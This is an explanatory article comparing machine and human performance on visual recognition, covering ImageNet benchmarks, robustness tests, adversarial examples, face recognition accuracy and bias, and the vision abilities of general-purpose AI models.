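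Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "desk" may also contain a laptop and a mug, so a program that answers "laptop" has not really made a mistake. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph. The top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the official label.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
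|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% |

The sudden improvement in 2012 came from a single entry, AlexNet. The runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the winner's the year before, so without AlexNet the contest would have shown no progress that year. In 2013 the vast majority of teams entered convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all did. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the 2015 figure and a winning error of 2.25% for 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification task.

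### The human error rate of 5.1%

Reports that computers had overtaken people at recognising objects compared the computers' results with a human error rate of 5.1%. That figure comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who describes labelling 1,500 of the test photographs in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. He built a web page that showed each photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category, and practised on 500 photographs before starting. He took about a minute per photograph on average, and several minutes for some of the dogs, birds and monkeys.

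Karpathy got about 76 of the 1,500 photographs wrong, and GoogLeNet got 102 wrong. Their mistakes were mostly on different photographs, with only 30 missed by both. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed about 37% of Karpathy's mistakes to fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another 24% to his not realising that the right category was on the list. Fine distinctions accounted for only 7% of GoogLeNet's mistakes. About a fifth of its mistakes involved objects that looked small or thin in the photograph, such as an ant on a flower stem, and Karpathy made no mistakes of that kind. The network also had trouble with photographs that had added colour effects, and with drawings, statues and plush toys.

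A second person practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. Nearly half of the mistakes came from overlooking the right category. The contest therefore tests memory for a long list of names as well as eyesight, and "human level" means the level of someone who has studied the list. On the 204 photographs that both people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, about half GoogLeNet's error rate of 4.9%.

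In February 2015, He and colleagues reported an error of 4.94%, which they believed to be the first result below the human figure. The difference was too small to mean much, because Karpathy's result came from only 1,500 photographs and, allowing for chance, his true error rate could have been anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. The 4.94% also came from combining six networks, the best of which had an error of 5.71% on its own. ResNet's 3.57%, later the same year, is clearly below Karpathy's range. By the contest's measure, a network had beaten one trained person by the end of 2015.

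He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Their networks made no mistakes in 113 of the categories but missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. They added that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases that are trivial for people.

### A comparison with five trained people

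Allowing a program five guesses is generous when several categories are closely related. ImageNet includes five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five and be sure of a correct answer. Allowing only one guess is too strict when a photograph shows several objects, such as a laptop on a desk, but has a single label. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) instead allowed one guess and counted it as correct if it named anything in the picture. To establish which labels were correct, three of them reviewed 182,597 answers that 72 networks had given to about 40,000 photographs. About 18% of the original ImageNet photographs they reviewed had more than one correct label.

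Five of the researchers then served as the human competitors. They trained on 3,000 other photographs, wrote a guide to the finer distinctions and consulted a dog show judge. Three of them had already seen the test photographs while reviewing the networks' answers, so they stayed away from the data for six months. The other two had never seen the test photographs. All five labelled the same 2,000 photographs, half from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers had collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The labellers took a median of 36 hours each.

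| Share correct | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network in 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

On the original photographs, the best network's accuracy was within the human range. All five people did better than the networks of early 2015, by 3 to 9 percentage points, so the first claims of superhuman accuracy do not hold under the new scoring. People had the most trouble with animals, and all five mislabelled the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, even the least accurate person did better than the best network.

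The results on ImageNetV2 are stronger evidence that the networks haven't matched people. The new photographs were meant to be just like the old ones, and people's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Every network lost accuracy, typically 5 to 8 points, including the best one, which had trained on a billion pictures from Instagram. The networks had evidently come to depend on something about the original photographs that people didn't need. The comparison is limited because it involved only five people, who had all co-written the study and were unusually motivated. But more ordinary participants would mainly have done worse on the dogs, and it is hard to see why they would have found new photographs of everyday objects harder than old ones.

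Networks have since closed the gap on the original photographs. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 study of the remaining mistakes, reports that the best models scored above 97% under the rule that allows several correct labels, about level with the best of the five people. Its reviewers found that nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers. Some 40% were obviously wrong to a person, though, so even the best models still made some mistakes that people wouldn't. *Are we done with ImageNet?* found that the gains of recent networks were substantially smaller when measured with freshly collected labels, apparently because some of the progress on ImageNet had come from better predicting how its original labellers would label a picture.

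### Household objects in odd positions

People usually photograph chairs upright, from the front and in a room, so few photographs on the internet show a chair lying on a bed. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet to test how networks perform without this regularity. They paid people to photograph household objects at home, with instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to stand. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. It has no training set because it is meant to test networks trained on other pictures. The leading networks of the time were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

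Some of the loss came from clutter rather than odd positions, since Ali Borji later recovered a good part of it by cropping the photographs to the object. Even so, the test supported a suspicion that several vision researchers already held. In Nautilus' *Computers and Humans ‘See’ Differently. Does It Matter?*, the computer scientist John Tsotsos called classification "low-hanging fruit", because a network can manage it by finding correlations in a massive set of pictures. He doubted that correlations would be enough for tasks such as identifying an object by viewing it from several angles, and he predicted that deep learning systems would stall.

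Scores on ObjectNet have kept rising. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned in 2021 from 400 million pictures and their captions, scored 72.3%. A network trained only on ImageNet scored 32.6%, although the two were equally accurate on ImageNet. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported 87.6% for ViT-22B, a network with 22 billion adjustable numbers. It is a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and learns which to combine, whereas a convolutional network slides filters across the image. None of these models trained on ObjectNet. Most of the improvement seems to have come from larger and more varied collections of training pictures, which must include more chairs in strange places, so it is unclear how far the models have learned to cope with a truly unfamiliar view.

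### Texture, shape and distorted pictures

Texture was one regularity that networks relied on. Russakovsky and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2014, when the best programs in the contest together recognised 94.6% of objects with a little surface texture but only 90.5% of those with none. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this directly by repainting photographs with software so that shape and texture didn't match, for example giving a cat the skin of an elephant. They then asked people and networks what each picture showed. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50 did so only 22% of the time and went by texture the other 78%.

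ResNet-50 had learned to rely more on texture than on shape, although networks of this kind can combine edges into parts and parts into objects, as the usual account says they do. Texture is often enough to identify objects in ordinary photographs, so training gives a network no reason to learn cues that are harder to find. Geirhos and colleagues confirmed this by training the same network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for identifying the objects. Its answers then matched the shape rather than the texture 81% of the time. ViT-22B, which was trained on a vast number of ordinary pictures, reached 87%, still below the human figure.

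Geirhos was also among the researchers who tested people and networks on pictures distorted by noise, blur or low contrast, or reduced to outlines. In their 2017 and 2018 experiments, people did far better than networks on most of these distortions. By 2021 the comparison included 52 networks and 85,000 judgements by 90 people, and the best networks were more accurate than the people on most of the tests. The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and might have done better with more time. Even networks of quite different designs tended to fail on the same pictures, while people failed on others. Networks trained on much larger collections of pictures were closer to people in this respect as well, though a considerable difference remained.

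### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify almost any photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to see. The method resembles training, but the attacker works out how each pixel affects the error and changes the pixels to increase it, leaving the network as it is. In a demonstration by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a network was 57.7% confident that a photograph showed a panda. After the brightness of each pixel was changed by less than 1%, the network was 99.3% confident that the photograph showed a gibbon.

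Goodfellow's explanation was that a great many tiny changes add up. Suppose a network's score for "gibbon" were simply a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in an image, each between 0 and 1. If the attacker shifts every number by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the score, the combined effect is:

150,528 × 0.007 ≈ 1,054

If all the weights are about the same size, changing 1,054 of those numbers from one extreme to the other would have the same effect. A person would notice that at once but cannot see the original change, because it is spread so thinly over the picture.

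The best defence so far is to generate such pictures during training and teach the network the right answers. This helps but has not solved the problem. By 2024 the best defended networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, classified about 79% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly in one guess, and about 60% after an attacker had changed each pixel by up to 1.6% of the brightness range. An undefended network scores close to zero under the same attack. On a simpler test with small pictures in ten categories, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on attacked pictures in 2024. They estimated that people would score about 90% on these, since some of the changes had made the object hard to identify.

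Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that some adversarial pictures also mislead people who see them only briefly. But nobody has found a faint pattern that makes a person with time to look mistake a panda for a gibbon. Adversarial examples take deliberate effort to make and hardly ever arise in ordinary photographs, so they are a poor measure of a network's everyday accuracy. They matter a great deal where someone has a reason to deceive the system, and machines remain much worse than people at resisting them.

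### Finding every instance of a named thing

By 2025 specialist vision systems could do more than choose one label out of 1,000. Meta's Segment Anything Model 3, or SAM 3, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in a photograph or short video. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025, *SAM 3*) trained it on 4 million different phrases. Their main test for photographs pairs pictures with nearly 52,000 phrases. In most of the pairs the named object is absent, to test whether the model wrongly finds a match.

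The score is the product of two measurements. The first is the correlation, at most 1, between the model's judgements of whether the thing is in the picture and the truth. The second, out of 100, is how well the model's outlines match those people drew. SAM 3 scored 0.82 and 66.1, which gives about 54, and people scored 0.94 and 77.0, which gives about 72. Carion and colleagues put SAM 3 at 74% of human performance. The next best system scored 24.6 overall.

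The human score measures how closely trained annotators agree with one another, so it depends on which annotators are compared. Three people outlined the objects for each phrase that applied to the image, and Carion and colleagues used the two who agreed best. On a sample of these phrases, people scored 76.2 by that method but only 55.5 when pairs were picked at random. People disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame, or how many separate pieces of broccoli are on a plate. SAM 3 had a similar advantage, since its answer was scored against whichever of the three people it matched best. The comparison is therefore reasonably fair, but the human score of 72.8 is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical person would score against another.

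The gap varies a lot with the kind of picture. In crowded scenes, SAM 3 scored 61.1 and people scored 70.4. On phrases for common things from an online encyclopedia's database, it scored 42.5 and people scored 71.6. For video, Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 reached over 80% of the human score on a measure of how well it finds and follows objects. On the stricter measure they used for photographs, the same results are 57–71% of the human score, depending on the set of videos.

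SAM 3 does worse on specialist images. Carion and colleagues tested it on 100 image collections from specialist fields, using each collection's own labels as prompts and giving it no examples. On a scale of 0 to 100, it scored 2.6 on medical images and 9.0 on industrial ones. After training on ten examples of each kind of object, it scored 25.7 and 40.4, and with all the available training images, 52.5 and 68.4. The initial scores were low partly because the labels were often jargon that a layperson would not know either. SAM 3 is also weak on aerial photographs. In *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026), it averages 39.1 on four sets of them, compared with 47.0 for the best system trained for such images.

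Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, returned to the question of texture and shape by asking SAM 3 to find things that were not in 2,146 edited photographs. When they changed an object's surface pattern, for example by painting a suitcase like a giraffe and asking for a giraffe, SAM 3 accepted the wrong name in 10.3% of cases. When they changed the background, for example by putting a teddy bear in the snow and asking for a polar bear, it did so in 7.9%. Both rates are low, given that similar tricks used to work well on neural networks. But when they kept an object's shape and changed its material, SAM 3 accepted the wrong name in 66.3% of cases, for example outlining an aeroplane-shaped cloud as a "real airplane".

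In that last group, SAM 3 relies on shape, as people did with Geirhos's cat, but it errs because it does not account for the word "real". Its designers built it for simple noun phrases, not for requests that need reasoning. Liang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, check SAM 3's answers. Errors over materials fell from 66.3% to 29.2%, while errors over backgrounds rose from 7.9% to 12.0%.

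## Have machines matched people at recognising faces?

All faces share the same layout, so a program that recognises people must detect much smaller differences than those between a mug and a flowerpot. It must also work on people who were not in its training photographs, whereas the networks in the ImageNet contest chose from a fixed list of categories.

### From a photograph to a list of numbers

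A typical program finds the face, lines it up, turns it into a list of numbers, and compares that list with another. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) described such a system, which they had built at Facebook. DeepFace locates six points on the face, at the eyes, nose and mouth, and then shifts, rotates and resizes the picture until those points sit in standard positions. This can't correct for a head turned to one side, so DeepFace locates another 67 points, fits them to an average three-dimensional head, and redraws the face as if from the front. On a standard benchmark, DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time at best, but only 94.3% with the flat alignment alone and 87.9% with no alignment.

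A convolutional network then turns the aligned face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Google's *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used 128 numbers per face. The network is trained only to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and different lists for photographs of different people. Engineers don't choose what each number represents, such as the width of the nose.

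FaceNet learned this from groups of three photographs, two of one person and one of a stranger. The distance between two faces is the sum of the squared differences between their lists, and FaceNet scales the lists so that this lies between 0 and 4. For every group, the training aims for:

distance between the two photographs of one person + 0.2 < distance to the stranger's photograph

Suppose the two photographs of one person are 0.9 apart and the stranger's is 1.0 away. The left side is then 1.1, which gives an error of 0.1 because it is that much too large. Backpropagation adjusts the network to reduce the error, which pulls the matching photographs together and pushes the stranger's away. Once the stranger's photograph is far enough away, the error is zero and the group no longer changes the network.

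Most strangers look nothing alike, so Schroff and colleagues searched each batch of about 1,800 photographs for lookalikes to train on. Picking the closest strangers early in training could make the network produce the same list of numbers for every face, so they picked strangers who were slightly farther away than the matching photograph but still inside the 0.2 margin. They trained on 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people, at least 20 times as many pictures as DeepFace had. FaceNet needed only a tight crop of the face, moved and resized, without three-dimensional alignment.

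The program judges that two photographs show the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a chosen threshold. This also works for faces that were not in the network's training data, so an operator can add a new person by storing that person's embedding, which is a list of numbers.

### Why searching is harder than checking

A program can make two kinds of mistake. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people in which it decides they are the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of one person in which it decides they are different people. A stricter threshold for declaring a match lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so neither rate means much without the other.

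Face verification needs one comparison, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the photograph in the passport. Face identification usually needs one comparison for every face in the collection. With a false match rate of one in a million, searching 10 million faces for someone who isn't among them gives:

10,000,000 comparisons × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false matches

To get a false match in only one such search in a thousand, the rate would have to be one in 10 billion, and a threshold that strict would also reject more true matches. However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main independent tests of face recognition, notes in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* that some programs adjust their scores to the collection or search it through an index instead of comparing every face, and that for some of these the rate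 of false alarms stays flat as the collection grows.

Police searches have often used no similarity threshold. The program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, and a person decides whether any of them match. The program still returns eight faces if the culprit isn't in the collection.

### DeepFace and the 97.5% human score

DeepFace scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 6,000 pairs of web photographs of celebrities. People had scored 97.53%, a difference of about 11 pairs, and Taigman and colleagues described DeepFace as on the brink of human accuracy. FaceNet passed the human score a year later with 99.63%, or about 22 mistakes.

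The human score came from a 2009 study by Neeraj Kumar and colleagues, who showed people tightly cropped faces. When people saw the whole photograph, they scored 99.20%. With the face blanked out they still scored 94.27%, apparently by using hair, clothes and background. Professionals took most of the photographs, and about three-quarters showed men. FaceNet beat even the 99.20% human score, but the benchmark was easy, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles hard cases.

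### Examiners, super-recognisers and students

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) set a much harder test in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They chose 20 pairs of roughly frontal photographs that had been difficult for both people and the programs of 2006. Eight of the pairs came from a set that those programs had got wrong every time.

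The participants included forensic examiners, who compare faces for use in court, and reviewers, who do quicker comparisons for police. There were also super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces but usually have no training. Fingerprint examiners served as a control group with forensic training but none in faces, and students represented the general public. Everyone except the students had three months to make the comparisons and could use image software.

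Participants rated each pair from −3 (surely different people) to +3 (surely the same person). The accuracy score is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1.

| Group or program | Median score |
|---|---|
| 57 forensic examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 forensic reviewers | 0.87 |
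| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Program from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Program from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Earlier program from 2017 | 0.85 |
| Later program from 2017 | 0.96 |

In two years, programs improved from the level of a typical student to that of a typical examiner. I put less weight on the best program's lead over the examiners.

There are only 96 ways to compare one of the 12 same-person pairs with one of the 8 different-person pairs, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.96 amounts to about three comparisons. Individual scores also varied widely. About 35% of the examiners beat the best program, while every specialist group had at least one member who scored below the median student.

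Phillips and colleagues also averaged judgements, after converting the programs' scores to the human scale. One examiner averaged with the best program reached a median of 1.0, better than two examiners together. Four examiners together, or three super-recognisers, also reached 1.0. Ten students together reached 0.88, less than one typical examiner. Combining people with programs helped, which suggests that the two tend to make mistakes on different pairs.

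The two kinds of human expert also work differently. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners used the whole rating scale and agreed with one another more, while super-recognisers mostly gave very confident answers.

### Strangers and familiar faces

Matching a stranger's face to a photograph is hard, even for people who do it for a living. In 2014 David White and colleagues had Australian passport officers compare a person standing in front of them with a photograph. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

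People find it even harder to check a list of similar faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports a test modelled on the work of passport staff, who check the candidates that a program returns. Students were right 46% of the time, forensic examiners 69% and super-recognisers 76%. Police rely on this kind of check when a program returns faces without requiring a minimum similarity score. Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches produced false matches.

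People recognise faces they know far better than unfamiliar ones. In 2011 Rob Jenkins and colleagues shuffled 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities, 20 of each, and asked people to make one pile per person. British participants, who didn't know the celebrities, typically made seven or eight piles, and none made two. Dutch participants, who knew them, sorted the photographs almost perfectly. Mike Burton and colleagues had found a similar difference in 1999 using poor security video of university lecturers. Students who knew the lecturers recognised them easily, while other students and experienced police officers did badly.

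"Human level" for faces can mean matching strangers as well as ordinary adults do, or recognising friends as well as they do. Programs have passed ordinary adults at matching strangers, which people do poorly. Recognising friends is a much higher standard, because people can do it from a blurred glimpse across the street. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the NIST scientist who presents its face tests, rates programs as far superior on people we don't know but says humans may still be better on people we know well. This is his expert judgement rather than a measured result. A fair test would have to give the program many photographs of each person, since a friend has seen the face from many angles over many years.

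### NIST's recent results

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests programs on photographs that developers never see. The largest improvement came with convolutional networks. According to NIST, by 2018 at least 30 developers had programs that beat the best one from late 2013. Grother illustrates the change with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them, but programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that photographs of two different people would produce less than once in two million comparisons.

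By 2020, the best programs missed only 0.25% to 0.35% of matching pairs on well-controlled photographs, at one false match per million for visa photographs and one per 100,000 for police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. Good results now extend well beyond the leading programs. In a 2026 update covering more than 350 programs, the one ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of matching pairs at one false match per million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The passport officers' 14% came from a different task, but adjusting for that could not plausibly close such a large gap.

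Searches of very large collections have improved too. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company, announced top results in NIST's identification test. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) adds that the company came first in every mugshot test, including a search of 12 million people, and that its errors on visa photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Grother estimates that a person can remember around 5,000 faces, far too few to attempt such a search.

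Grother also tried the programs on himself, placing a 2004 portrait among photographs of 12 million other people and searching for it with other photographs of himself. Programs from about 2023 matched a photograph with his head turned 60 degrees. In the 2026 version, programs matched a full profile. A test of one face can't measure error rates, but it shows how much variation the programs can now handle from one stored photograph. They still failed on a few of his photographs.

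### What still causes mistakes

Grother says that a search with a leading program will always succeed if the person is in the collection, the stored photograph isn't too old, and the new one is genuine and reasonably clear. Most of the remaining failures come from cases that don't meet these conditions.

- **Ageing.** Faces change fastest in adolescence. A Clearview AI program from 2024, searching 1.6 million border photographs, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph was ten years old and dated from their early teens. Accuracy was best for people first photographed between 30 and 60.
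- **Angle.** Turning the head sideways makes programs miss more true matches and also, at the same threshold, accept more false ones.
- **Low resolution.** A face only 32 by 24 pixels in size can get a high score against a stranger's photograph. The program doesn't simply fail to find a match, as one might expect, but may confidently find the wrong one.
- **Twins.** About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, and programs often can't separate them. Apple gives a false match rate of about one in a million for the face unlocking on its phones, but warns that it is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13.

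Grother thinks people may still be better than programs at telling twins apart when the photographs are good. An examiner can look for a small feature, such as a mole, that appears in only one of the pictures.

### Errors by sex, age and origin

In 2019 NIST tested whether nearly 200 programs from nearly 100 developers were equally accurate for different groups of people. It used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US government databases and found that the accuracy of most programs varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth.

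The two kinds of error vary for different reasons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend heavily on photo quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or short people at an angle. Better photography helps with both. False matches differ between groups even in excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the training pictures included too few people from some groups.

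The differences in false matches are also much larger. In its December 2025 update, NIST reports that false matches are generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions. With one program, a threshold that gives about three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall gave one in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 between Nigerian women over 65. Other programs have far smaller gaps between groups. NIST estimates that West African women's false match rate is about 4 times that of Eastern European women with one program and about 60 times with another, so the problem can be at least partly fixed.

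Searching a large collection magnifies such differences. NIST gives a made-up example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the collection, and false match rates of one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men:

Women: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2 false matches per search

Men: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008 false matches per search

Searches for women who aren't in the collection would produce a false alarm nearly one time in five, compared with about one in 125 for men, even though the collection contains four times as many men. In live surveillance, almost everyone who passes the camera is absent from the collection, so most of these errors affect bystanders. The US Federal Trade Commission found that a system at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had produced thousands of false matches.

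People have a similar weakness, since they are generally worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they rarely meet. Uneven accuracy therefore doesn't put programs below human level, but a program with a good average score can still work badly for some groups.

### Recognising a person and reading an emotion

NIST tests face recognition separately from other kinds of face analysis, such as age estimation. Emotion recognition is harder to test because there is no reliable set of correct answers. Documents can establish whose face is in a photograph, but emotion labels usually record what other people think the face shows, and they often disagree. In AffectNet, a large collection of labelled faces, two annotators agreed on only about 61% of the pictures that both had labelled.

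Researchers disagree about how closely facial expressions match feelings. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued from the 1960s onwards that a few basic emotions each have a characteristic expression that people everywhere recognise. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found the link too weak to infer a feeling from a face alone. In the studies they examined, people scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating.

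Alan Cowen and colleagues offered some support for Ekman's side in 2021. They used a neural network to label expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But they had no record of what the people in the videos felt, and their network had learned its labels from human judgements. A program trained this way could label a man angry, as most onlookers would, when he is only trying to read a distant sign.

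## How well do today's general-purpose AI models see?

SAM 3 and the face recognition programs each do one kind of visual task. Multimodal models, which are general-purpose AI models that accept images as well as text, have to handle every kind. A user can photograph a fuse box and ask which switch is off, then send a chart, a chest X-ray or a drawing of a maze. Usually, a component called the vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into lists of numbers, which the rest of the model processes together with the user's question.

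No single test covers that range. The best models do better than people on some of the tests published in 2026, but on others they miss a third or more of the questions, including ones that ordinary adults answer in under a minute.

### GPT-4o on standard vision tasks

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on tasks that vision researchers had long used to compare specialist programs. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Specialist programs draw boxes and outlines or map distances. Most of the models tested could answer only in words, so the researchers broke every task into questions with short text answers.

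To find a sheep, the researchers divided the picture into nine parts, asked the model which parts contained some of the sheep, discarded the others and repeated this on the rest. To outline things, they split the picture into small patches of similar colour and texture and asked what each patch showed. To judge distance, they asked which of two patches was farther from the camera, for many pairs, and computed the ordering that best fitted the answers. These step-by-step questions revealed abilities that a direct request missed. On a lenient measure of finding objects, GPT-4o scored 17.7 out of 100 when it had to give the coordinates of a box straight away, and 60.6 with the step-by-step questions.

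The procedure also costs precision, because a patch can straddle the edge of an object. Ramachandran and colleagues measured this cost by putting the specialists' answers through the same steps:

| Task | GPT-4o | Specialist | Specialist limited to the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in an ImageNet photograph | 77.2% | 90.9% | not needed |
| Draw boxes around objects (0 to 100) | 31.9 | 80.2 | 51.5 |
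| Label every part of a scene (0 to 100) | 44.9 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Outline the object at a given point (0 to 100) | 59.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 |
| Say which of two patches is farther away | 70.6% | no score | 93.7% |

GPT-4o did worse than the specialist models on every task, even under equal restrictions. On ImageNet, only the official label counted as correct, so the percentages are not comparable with the human scores from Shankar and colleagues, who counted any correct label. The study includes no human scores of its own.

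GPT-4o was weakest at working out three-dimensional shape. It scored 70.6% on judging distance, but it still scored 54.2% when given a blank picture, apparently because the models tend to assume that whatever is higher up is farther away. It did worse at judging which way surfaces face. Its answers for left against right had a correlation of −0.14 with the truth, so it was slightly more inclined to mix the two up than to get them right. Of the seven models, o4-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, did best on most of these three-dimensional tasks. Its correlation for left against right was still only 0.22, compared with about 0.64 for specialist models limited to the same steps.

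### Six models and 34 capabilities

By September 2026, the comparison with specialists had changed. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on questions from 55 existing benchmarks, grouped into 34 capabilities. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The paper also lists a human score for 16 of the capabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six models on all 16 except video understanding, where Muse Spark was slightly ahead.

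| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about medical images | 86.0 | 45.5 |
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Science problems with pictures | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| Finding a described object in a picture | 93.1 | 96.2 |
| Reasoning in three dimensions or across several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
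| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Understanding driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| Understanding video | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Finding a described object in three dimensions | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscope images of cells and tissue | 23.8 | 82.0 |

GPT-6 Astra matched or beat people on five capabilities and trailed them on eleven. Its two large leads were in medicine and mathematics, where the questions depend on knowledge as much as on sight. People led by about ten points on tasks that depend mostly on looking carefully, such as counting or telling similar things apart.

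The human scores need careful interpretation because Rasheed and colleagues copied them from figures published by the benchmarks' creators, who had tested different kinds of people. Few laypeople could tell types of cell nucleus apart in a microscope image, so the 82.0 presumably comes from people with training. The visual recognition row is also hard to interpret. Its specialist score comes from two systems, one of which searches large photographs for small details, so the row seems to combine at least two tests, and the human score may belong to only one of them. This makes the row's 22-point gap weaker evidence than the 11-point gap in counting.

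GPT-6 Astra outperformed specialist programs on two central vision tasks, whereas GPT-4o had been well behind them. It scored 89.1 at finding objects in crowded pictures, compared with 78.4 for the specialist program, and 81.3 at outlining things from a description, compared with 77.0 for a system built on SAM 3. The GPT-4o study used different pictures and scoring, so the two models' scores cannot be compared directly.

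GPT-6 Astra was still weak at precise measurement. Its error in estimating distances was 0.63, compared with 0.44 for the specialist, and its error in reconstructing a scene in three dimensions from several pictures was more than twice the specialist's. It scored 26.4 at finding objects in satellite and aerial pictures, while the specialist scored 75.5. It was also unreliable at restoring damaged pictures, which it does together with a separate image generator. They produced a bright, convincing version of a dark photograph of a bowling alley, but it showed five pins instead of four and changed the lettering on a banner.

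The six models differed much more on some tasks than on others. All six scored between 93 and 99 at reading text. GPT-6 Astra and Qwen 3.8-Max scored 89.1 and 87.0 at finding objects, while Fable 5 scored 31.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 75.2 at locating a person's joints, and Fable 5 scored 19.6. A claim about AI vision that is right for one leading model can therefore be badly wrong for another released a few months earlier.

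Letting a model reason for longer raised some scores, including those for outlining objects and drawing three-dimensional boxes around them, but it could cost up to 13 times as much, sometimes for a small gain. Tools added at most 20% to the cost of a run. They let the model count objects, for instance, by marking each one and then counting the marks.

### Puzzles from children's books

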